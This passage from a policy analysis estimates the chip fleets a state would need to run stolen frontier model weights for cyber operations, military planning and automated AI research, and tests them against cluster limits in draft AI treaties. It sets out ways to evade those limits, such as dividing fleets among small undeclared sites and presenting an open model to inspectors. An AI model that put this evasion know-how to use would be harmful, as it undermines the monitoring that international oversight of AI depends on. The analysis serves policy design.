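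Supporting the staff and processing the flow of intelligence would together take about 700 H100e. A state without the developer's serving software would need about 2,000, assuming as before that it gets a third of the developer's output per chip. If each member of the staff used 25 million tokens a day, the total would be nearly 10,000 with good software and nearly 30,000 without it. Military planning therefore falls between the 1,000 and 10,000 H100e reference sizes, probably nearer 1,000. All but the smallest versions of this use are well above the 16 H100e threshold in the MIRI draft.

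### What a stolen model would add

The same chips could run an open model such as Kimi K3, and China's own companies make several of the strongest open models. A frontier model's weights are worth stealing for military planning only if a model better than the open ones leads to better or faster decisions, and there is little evidence that it does.

According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known result about Maven, and it is for the whole system. Palantir didn't announce that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so the gain probably came mostly from computer vision and from having the data in one place. CSIS also cites an anonymous official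 who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The fivefold figure compares using a language model with using none, and a state can download a language model without stealing one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a slightly better test. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon replaced it with other companies' models. By September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to them, including all of Maven, according to Emil Michael, its technology chief. He told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his own decision and gave no measurements. These are all closed models, so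 a successful switch between them doesn't show that an open model would do as well.

Other officials have argued that few models are good enough. The Justice Department said that only three were suitable for "mission-critical operations" on secret and top-secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. It said this in a lawsuit in which it was trying to keep the power plant for xAI's data centres running. Suitability for a classified network may depend on security approval and contracts as much as on the model's quality.

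The tools around the model may matter more than the model itself. The official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil said he could do as much in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The explanation given was that the government systems lacked agents and connections to other software. If that is right, a state might gain more by building good tools around an open model than by stealing a closed one and running it in a bare chat window.

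A wargame could directly measure how much a closed model improves military plans compared with an open model or none. Researchers would give equally experienced staffs the same crisis, assign each staff to one of the three conditions, and have judges score the plans without knowing which model, if any, each staff had used. Pentagon officials have cited no such trial in support of their claims about Maven. A trial would be expensive because each run occupies a whole staff, and differences in skill between staffs could easily hide the model's effect.

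The evidence on military planning is much weaker than the evidence on cyber operations. AISI can repeat the same cyber attack many times and count the successes, and its joint test with CAISI measured the gap between the best closed models and Kimi K3. The token counts for military planning come from a real war, but officials with an interest in the programme supplied them, and striking 13,000 targets doesn't show that a staff chose the right ones. According to Breaking Defense, the bombing hit a school on the first day of the war, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence, and a better language model would not necessarily have caught the error.

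## Automated AI research: laboratory figures and forecasts

AI companies already use their own models for research on a large scale, and two have published figures. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the total may be higher.

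Anthropic also used a scale from Epoch AI to rate how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and applies the solution without human help. By August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level, AL4, the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

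OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. An agent-workday differs from a worker-day, which measures completed work.

OpenAI's figures on completed work are more modest. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also spent very few of their output tokens on high-level planning. OpenAI still believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

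Researchers' spending gives a rough estimate of the hardware they use. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In AISI's test on its harder cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million tokens, most of them input. At that price, $600 buys 260 million tokens and $7,000 buys 3 billion. At the earlier rate of 200 to 500 million mixed tokens per H100e per day, the median researcher would keep about one H100e busy and the researcher at the 90th percentile 6 to 15. A thousand researchers at the 90th percentile would need 6,000 to 15,000 H100e, though list prices are a poor guide to hardware use.

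### The fleet behind 30,000 agents

Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents allows a more direct estimate. If each agent writes 50 to 100 tokens a second, together they write 1.5 to 3 million tokens a second. At the fleet average of 460 tokens a second per H100e, that takes about 3,300 to 6,500 H100e. The model in the 10-trillion-parameter example writes 175 tokens a second per chip, which raises the estimate to between 8,600 and 17,000.

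| Basis | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Fleet average, 50 to 100 tokens a second each | 3,300 to 6,500 H100e |
| SemiAnalysis's coding sessions on H200s, nine per chip | 3,300 H200s |
| SemiAnalysis's coding sessions on H200s, three per chip | 10,000 H200s |
| 10-trillion-parameter model, 50 to 100 tokens a second each | 8,600 to 17,000 H100s |
| Memory for 128,000 tokens each, 10-trillion-parameter model | 9,500 H100s |

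The agents may write far more slowly than this. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to Mint, which is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. If each decision took 413 output tokens, the median per request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, an agent would average only 5 tokens a second, and the writing alone would need about 340 H100e. But an agent waiting for a test to finish still has a cache taking up memory. Unless the operator moves that cache to slower memory, the number of chips needed depends more on memory than on speed. The range of 3,300 to 17,000 H100e therefore seems reasonable. A state that got only a third of the developer's output per chip would need 10,000 to 50,000 H100e.

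At 50 to 100 tokens a second, the agents would complete 16,000 to 320,000 worker-days of work every day, and at 5 tokens a second they would complete 1,700 to 17,000. Anthropic's research has sped up far less than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

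Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but regards that share as very uncertain. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the gain. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling is a large effect, but it is small compared with thousands of extra worker-days, because research also depends on people choosing what to try and on experiments that take time and chips. Token output is therefore a much weaker guide to results in research than in a search for software flaws.

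### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over almost all AI research by the end of 2027. A supplement to it, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how much computing power this would take. The estimates for chip production draw on public information about the industry. The estimates for how a company divides its chips among uses are, in Dean's words, "a best guess", and they depend on AI improving as fast as the scenario assumes.

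The forecast gives the leading company about 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027. The company uses 6% of them, about 400,000, to run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model as research agents, each at 230 tokens a second. A "copy" is one session, which earlier sections call an agent, so the ratio is about 1.3 H100e per agent.

That ratio assumes a chip the company designs for inference. Dean expects each one to equal 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory bandwidth, with 17.8 TB of memory. The weights take 5 TB at 4-bit, and each agent's cache works out to 25 GB. If a single chip holds the weights and serves 440 agents, it reads 16 TB at every step and gives each agent 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share one set of weights and serve ten agents, each agent gets about 1,350. The forecast's 230 tokens a second falls between these rates. Four chips sharing one set of weights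 and serving 300 agents would reach it by reading 12.5 TB per step in 4.3 milliseconds.

A thief with ordinary H100s would have less bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic than the forecast's hardware provides. The forecast's agents together use as much bandwidth as 800,000 H100s provide, or about 2.7 H100s per agent. The next table applies both ratios to the reference fleets.

| Fleet | Agents at 1.3 H100e each (special inference chips) | Agents at 2.7 H100s each |
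|---|---|---|
| 16 | model does not fit | model does not fit |
| 1,000 | 750 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 3,750 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 37,500 |

These are far fewer agents than the same fleets could run at ten tokens a second, mostly because the forecast's agents are so fast. The forecast's total output is about 172 tokens a second per H100e, almost the same as in the earlier 10-trillion-parameter example. The match is partly luck, because Dean assumes a model that is as demanding to run as if all its parameters were active, with a cache more than ten times as large per token, but also assumes better chips that reach their full stated bandwidth.

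Some of the forecast's assumptions have held up well. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and fourfold growth would bring it to 7 million by the end of 2026, just as Dean expected for early 2027. Other numbers are further off:

- Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 would have to increase tenfold in about half a year to match the forecast, although Anthropic's count covers only one platform.
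- Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 37 tokens a second, about a sixth of the forecast's speed.
- The best closed models of 2026 probably have 1 to 10 trillion parameters in total, with only a small share active, so they should cost less per token than the model in the forecast.

In the scenario, AI quadruples the pace of research progress in early 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's finding of a doubling as several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate is based on benchmark scores, while the scenario's multiplier describes research progress itself.

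In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027 and uses them in a national research project, but it stays behind because it has fewer chips. Dean projects that China's AI developers will have about 12% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027, or 12 million H100e, against 15 to 20 million for the leading company. China's 12 million is more than a hundred times the largest reference fleet, so the scenario offers little guidance on what a state with 10,000 chips could do.

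### Experiments, data and training

An agent can propose a change to how a model learns, but testing it requires training a model with the change. These test runs use the same chips as the agents. Dean's forecast keeps the agents at 6% of the company's computing throughout 2027 because running more of them would leave too little computing for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

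| Use of the leading company's chips | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents | 6% | 6% |
| Experiments | 14% | 35% |
| Generating training data | 27% | 22% |
| Training the main models | 30% | 20% |
| Customers and monitoring | 23% | 17% |

The company thus uses between two and six chips for experiments for every chip that runs agents. If the state wants better models and not just findings, it also needs chips for data and training, and the whole programme takes about 13 or 14 times as many chips as the agents alone.

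Stolen weights reduce this computing requirement only slightly. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Dean expects it to use a tenth of the company's training computing by early 2027, or 3% of its total computing. The rest of the training computing goes to improving an existing model, and a thief who wanted to improve the stolen model would need that computing too.

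The next table applies these proportions to a programme with 30,000 agents. In the second and third rows, the lower figures use the forecast's first-quarter shares and the higher figures use its fourth-quarter shares.

| What the state runs | H100e, model of GPT-5's presumed size | H100e, 10-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 3,300 to 6,500 | 8,600 to 17,000 |
| Agents and experiments | 11,000 to 44,000 | 29,000 to 120,000 |
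| Agents, experiments, data and training | 42,000 to 90,000 | 110,000 to 240,000 |

On the reference scale, the agents alone need about 10,000 H100e and a full research programme about 100,000. These estimates are much higher than those for cyber operations or military planning, and less certain, because the proportions come from one forecast of how one company might behave. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* mentions "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", citing MIT Technology Review. That would fit a full programme better than agents alone, but the report is second-hand and doesn't explain what the chips would do.

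A state could start with 3,000 agents. A full programme in the same proportions would need 4,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and would be a fraction of the size of Anthropic's. How much slower its research would go depends on how far good ideas can make up for running fewer experiments.

### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Economists ask whether ideas and experiments are substitutes or complements in AI research. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with clever agents can get by with few chips. If they are complements, more of one helps little without more of the other.

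Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model research as a loop. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The same chips can then train an abler model, and the abler model helps find still better algorithms. There is also a direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually a drag because the easy ideas go first. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra outside inputs when:

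effect of existing algorithms on discovery + (effect of AI ability on discovery × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The outside inputs include human labour and computing power for training. A thief who can't obtain more chips is close to the situation the condition describes, because his computing power stays fixed while his models and algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them suggest a figure of about 9%. If that is right, research on a fixed fleet would keep producing improvements but at a declining rate. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the return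 per point has been rising.

The need to run experiments could make the loop weaker than this. If AI ability and experiment computing are strong complements, improving the model adds less and less to discovery unless the supply of chips for experiments also grows. OpenAI, which has more chips than almost anyone, calls computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

The company's researchers seem to find spare chips valuable. In August, new security rules cut the computing power used for training experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving other models onto the freed chips.

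The case for substitution starts from how much better algorithms have already reduced the computing needed for training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they made training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700 times quicker by 2026, or about 2.5 times quicker each year. At that pace, an experiment at a given level of ability needs less than half as many chips each year, so a developer can run more experiments with the same number of chips. But developers discovered these algorithms while their computing power was growing rapidly, and Cunningham and colleagues count this as evidence that algorithmic progress has depended on such growth. Developers also need large experiments to find out whether an idea that works in a small model fails in a large one.

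METR's findings offer only limited support for substitution. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. According to Infobae, it has little confidence in the second conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if a company that keeps buying chips faces no bottleneck, a state that can't buy them might.

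Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing for experiments is separate from computing for training. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Allowing for those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so actual figures could refute the argument. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference, which would help settle the dispute.

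### How much slower a small fleet would be

Tadepalli uses a formula that makes it possible to estimate what a lack of experiments would cost a thief:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

The formula treats computing and labour, which includes both people and AI agents, as partial substitutes. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing would need about 6.6 times the labour to keep the same pace, and one with a hundredth would need about 43 times the labour.

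The formula comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff disagree with Anthropic about how much overall progress speeds up when labour does. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double it. Under the formula, software progress speeds up 2.4-fold when labour speeds up fivefold, and 7.6-fold when labour speeds up fortyfold. If Anthropic is right, agents matter less than the formula implies, and the chips for experiments matter more.

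The next table compares a state's experiments with those of the leading company in Dean's forecast for early 2027. That company has 14% of 7 million H100e, or 980,000. The third column assumes that the state somehow has as much research labour as the company. The last column assumes that the state's labour is smaller than the company's in the same proportion as its computing power.

| H100e for experiments | Share of the company's experiment computing | Pace with equal labour | Pace with labour reduced in proportion |
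|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 36% | 10% |

Assuming equal labour is generous to the state, since the company runs its agents on 400,000 H100e. The last column probably underestimates a country with many good researchers of its own. The formula may also not hold across such large differences in scale, because a fleet of 1,000 chips can't run some experiments. The formula also leaves out what a state could learn from published papers and other companies' open models, which would speed up its progress beyond what the table shows while it is behind.

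### Whether the theft is worth it for research

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model can be well worth stealing if it greatly speeds up research. If an internal model made OpenAI's research five times as fast, he writes, a country that stole it could speed up its own research fivefold. That would make it "dramatically easier" for a country that had fallen behind to overtake the leaders.

Several of the models speeding up Anthropic's research are unreleased, according to The Indian Express. Staff with access to the most capable one reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the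 company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

The claim that faster research would let the state overtake the leader is less convincing. The developer has the same model, so the theft removes the advantage the model gave it but not its advantage in chips. A state that would progress at a tenth of the leader's pace if neither had the model would, in Banerjee's example, fall to a fiftieth if only the leader had it. Stealing the model would return the state to a tenth, so it would gain from the theft but still fall further behind.

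The gain is also short-lived unless the thief can steal again. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a thief who took the first would have been two models behind by autumn. The news site The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace of progress. A thief with few chips would then fall behind even faster.

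Banerjee doubts that the weights would reveal much about how to do the research. They reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to produce it, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that revealing what drives the acceleration could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests that some of the most valuable knowledge is in the company's methods. But Banerjee points out that a thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of those methods too.

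The theft is therefore worth most to a state that already has skilled people and a large fleet of chips for experiments and training, but lacks a model as good as the leader's. China is the obvious candidate. Instead of building 100,000 H100e for automated research, such a state would need to free only enough of its existing chips to run the agents, perhaps 3,300 to 17,000 H100e with well-adapted software.

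## Which fleets a treaty would require to be declared

Most rules for large AI models count the computing that went into training, so someone who only runs a stolen model doesn't trigger them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the company that puts it on the market to notify the European Commission. In the United States, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

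A limit on training would affect the thief only if the thief trained the stolen model further. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI classes further training of any model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Members must report post-training that uses more than 10²² operations and may not exceed 10²³. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a thief could train a model with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, on about 32 billion tokens before having to report it. Removing the model's refusals would probably take far less training.

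*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres, two violations that inspectors would look for. A state that only runs a stolen model can commit only the second, so the relevant threshold is the size above which a cluster must be declared.

### Limits on the size of a cluster

The revoked American order also set a threshold of this kind. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast connections between its machines and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100e if the operations use 16-bit numbers. The order didn't specify a number length, so counting 8-bit operations would lower the threshold to about 50,000.

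*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, only three of which limit the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations a second (about 100 H100e with 16-bit numbers) and ban those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100e). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher, at about 1,000 and 100,000 H100e.

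The third is the MIRI draft, whose limit of 16 H100e is by far the lowest. Scher and colleagues give several reasons for it:

- Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their stated speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the draft bans it.
- Very few individuals own that many chips, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident.
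- A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find.

None of these reasons concerns what sixteen chips could do with a model someone else had trained. Scher and colleagues wrote that just running the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That is harder to maintain now that Anthropic has reported that, a year later, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research.

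Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be monitored. If the violation is running a stolen model, the limit for declaring a fleet should depend on the smallest fleet that can load the model and serve a useful number of agents. For models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, that fleet was 16 to 128 H100s, and memory requirements determined its size.

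### The memory limit of April 2026

*Article II*, an earlier version of the definitions in MIRI's draft, covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100e, regardless of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network.

In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. A cluster above either limit would have to be declared. The memory limit was meant to stop distributed training, in which many small sites each train on a different part of the data and combine the results. MIRI's simulations suggested that it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites.

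The change matters at least as much for inference. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls on China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 96 GB of memory. Under the original rule, an owner could have kept this many without declaring them:

16 × 990 ÷ 148 = 107 chips, with 107 × 96 = 10,272 GB of memory

The revised draft uses a slightly lower speed for the H100, which would make the number 106. Under the memory limit, it drops to 13 chips (1,280 ÷ 96).

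The 107 chips have slightly more memory than the 128 H100s in the earlier example, so they could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model and about 2,100 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each, or about 410 agents with 128,000 tokens each. At that longer length, three such sites could hold the 1,200 agents of a standing cyber campaign, and no site would be large enough on its own to require declaration.

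The agents would have been slow, because 107 H20s do no more arithmetic than sixteen H100s. If each agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes and nine tenths of that input is cached, a site could generate at most about 5,900 tokens a second with the 10-trillion-parameter model. That is 510 million tokens a day, or 64 to 640 worker-days. With Mistral Large 4, memory bandwidth would no longer limit the H20s, and their arithmetic capacity would allow nearly 30,000 tokens a second, about three times the output of sixteen H100s.

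An owner of H100s can still keep sixteen under the new limit. An owner of H200s, which have 141 GB each, could previously keep two eight-chip servers but can now keep only one. The table shows which models still fit within 1,280 GB, with no memory set aside for agents.

| Model | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Fits within 1,280 GB | Undeclared clusters needed for the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
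| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion parameters | 671 GB | 336 GB | At 8-bit and 4-bit | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | At 8-bit and 4-bit | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, Benjamin and Lawrence's 1.5 trillion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | At 4-bit only | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5, Li's 3.5 trillion | 3,500 GB | 1,750 GB | No | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, Li's 4.7 trillion | 4,700 GB | 2,350 GB | No | 2 |
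| Worked example, 10 trillion | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | No | 4 |

If Li's central estimates are right, the best closed models of 2026 are too large to fit on any single undeclared cluster under the memory limit. The limit will have this effect only while developers need models that large.

The limit doesn't cover the servers' ordinary memory, where an operator could store the weights that don't fit on the chips. But an H100 reads that memory about fifty times more slowly than its own memory. With the 10-trillion-parameter model, sixteen H100s would have to read more than 3,700 GB from the servers' memory for each step, so each agent would write about one token every three or four seconds, which is too slow for most purposes.

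Scher and colleagues name Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 server as an example of a covered cluster. Its 72 chips provide about 182 H100e of computing power and 13.4 TB of memory, each more than ten times the limit. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are also covered, even if no network connects them.

### Dividing a fleet among small sites

A state that needs more than sixteen chips could spread them over several buildings. This is much easier for inference than for training, because separate instances of a model don't need to exchange data while they run.

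Sixteen H100s running Mistral Large 4 generate about 9,200 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, and with about thirty times as much text coming in as going out, the site needs a connection of less than 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections. The draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second is about 2,500 times higher, so it would not restrict this kind of use.

Training needs far more communication than inference on separate instances, which have no updates to exchange. In a conventional training run, the chips combine their updates after every step. For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, those updates take up about 2.1 TB at two bytes per parameter. Sending them once at 25 gigabits a second would take eleven minutes, and a run has many thousands of steps. Distributed training methods reduce this traffic by combining updates less often or compressing them.

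The standing campaign's 130 to 400 H100e would fill 9 to 25 sites of sixteen chips each. Small sites produce only about 60% as much per chip as a very large pool, so the state might need 14 to 42 sites. The low estimate for 30,000 research agents is 3,300 H100e, which would fill about 210 sites, or about 340 after adjusting for the lower output of small sites.

A model too large for one site is harder to divide. The operator would have to give each site some of the model's layers and pass every token from site to site. Suppose eight sites of sixteen H100s share the 10-trillion-parameter model and its 2,096 agents. To keep every site busy, the operator divides the agents into eight groups, and at any moment each site works on a different group. Each site then has to reread its 625 GB of weights for every group of 262 agents. Reading the weights and caches takes about 54 milliseconds, so the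 eight sites together generate about 4,900 tokens a second. The same 128 chips in one place would generate about 22,000.

The connection between sites would still be adequate. If the intermediate result for one token takes 32 KB, the sites would have to pass on little more than one gigabit a second. But the state needs four or five times as many chips for the same output, which weakens the case for hiding a very large model this way.

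The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Members may not break up clusters to get below the limit, or move undeclared chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Agents in different buildings that share targets and results in a cyber campaign would probably count as working together. It is less clear whether the definition covers sites that each work through their own list of programs and send their findings to headquarters once a week.

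Enforcement is the larger problem. MIRI notes that although the original definition already banned distributed training, an evader could collect thousands of chips at small sites, and if inspectors found one, its operators could deny that it was part of anything bigger. That denial would be more believable for inference, because there would be little or no traffic between the sites to contradict it. A cyber campaign would also need only a few dozen sites, while MIRI expects a distributed training operation to need tens of thousands, each visited by technicians who might talk.

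### The three uses against each limit

The next table assumes a state keeps its whole fleet in one cluster. Each range runs from the low estimate with well-adapted software to the high estimate for a state that gets a third of the output per chip. The exception is the full research programme, whose range assumes well-adapted software throughout. "Partly" means the limit falls within the range.

| Use | Fleet in H100e | Above 16 (MIRI draft: declare) | Above 100 (*A Narrow Path*: licence) | Above 1,000 (*Keep the Future Human*: licence) | Above 10,000 (*A Narrow Path*: banned) | Above 100,000 (US order: report; *Keep the Future Human*: banned) |
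|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cyber operation | 16 to 128 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Standing cyber campaign | 130 to 1,200 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Search of 10,000 programs | 450 to 13,000 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Military planning | 700 to 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 30,000 research agents | 3,300 to 50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Full research programme | 42,000 to 240,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

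The American order would have covered only a large research programme. A limit of 100 H100e would cover nearly as much as a limit of 16, because only fleets for a single operation fall between the two. The highest estimate for military planning, nearly 30,000 H100e, exceeds the lower of the two bans' limits.

These results apply only if the state keeps its fleet together. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* limit the speed of a cluster, so a state could get below either licence limit by dividing its fleet among far fewer sites than it would need to get below the MIRI draft's limit. A fleet of 2,000 H100e would need 125 sites of sixteen chips under the MIRI draft, but only about 20 sites of 100 chips or two of 1,000 under the licence limits. A site with 100 H100s could also hold the 10-trillion-parameter model without splitting it across sites.

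### Higher, lower and later limits

One critic of the draft argued for a limit of about 64 H100s. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat one, and 64 would need about 50 years even if better algorithms cut the work to a tenth. A co-author replied that the draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, 500 times less than the critic had in mind. Sixty-four H100s could reach that threshold in about six months.

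The higher limit would make a large difference for a stolen model, because a single undeclared site could run almost the whole standing campaign on one of the best closed models. Sixty-four H100s have 5,120 GB of memory. At Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, GPT-5.5 would take up 2,350 GB at 4-bit precision, leaving room for about 1,100 agents with 25,000 tokens each.

Scher and colleagues think the limit might instead have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100e. According to a footnote in *Article II*, the current limit is already twice what the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe. Better algorithms are the main reason to lower it. Historically, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If the draft's ban on research didn't stop this, after one year sixteen chips could do what takes 48 today, and the limit would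 have to drop to about five to compensate.

Eight H100s could still run a stolen model of moderate size. Their 640 GB of memory is enough for Mistral Large 4 at 4-bit precision and about 130 agents with 25,000 tokens each. They couldn't hold GPT-5.5, whose weights alone would take 750 GB even by Benjamin and Lawrence's low estimate. Halving the limit would also double the number of sites a divided fleet would need, but it would bring many more university laboratories and small companies under monitoring.

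The draft's main text gives members 120 days to register all covered clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a slower schedule that starts with the largest ones:

| Deadline | Clusters to be registered | Uses that would fall due |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | Full research programme, larger fleets of research agents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Smaller fleets of research agents, larger planning fleets |
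| Day 100 | Above 100 | Most standing cyber campaigns, smaller planning fleets |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Most single cyber operations |

This order makes sense for training, because the largest clusters can break the limits soonest. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. The order suits cyber operations less well, because at the low estimate a state could search 10,000 programs for flaws in three months with 450 H100e, finishing before day 100. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged schedule gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

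### What a declared fleet could still do

A state might still be able to run a stolen model on a fleet it had declared. The draft treaty lets members keep using existing models, and monitoring under it is mainly meant to check that their chips aren't training new ones. For example, it allows chips to be connected with slow cables, which make training impractical but leave inference possible.

Other measures could expose the theft. Inspectors may ask operators to declare what their chips are doing, then rerun some of the work themselves to check. They would need the weights to rerun a stolen model's work, and they might recognise the model or ask where it came from. A state could avoid this by claiming to run an open model and keeping one ready for inspection, but the state would have to produce results that matched the declared work.

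Military and intelligence sites would probably face weaker checks. Scher and colleagues, who expect the agencies that run them to resist monitoring, propose using more automated methods at sensitive sites and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. The register could therefore list the location and number of chips of a 700 H100e fleet used for military planning, while other governments learned little about which model it ran.

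States outside the agreement would not have to declare anything. The draft would instead bar members from selling AI chips to those states, which would not affect chips they already had.

Automated AI research is the only use the draft restricts directly. It bans or controls research into better training methods for general-purpose models, regardless of how many chips the research uses. Inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish agents working on training methods from agents doing ordinary programming, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor inference.

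## Whether an undeclared fleet would be found

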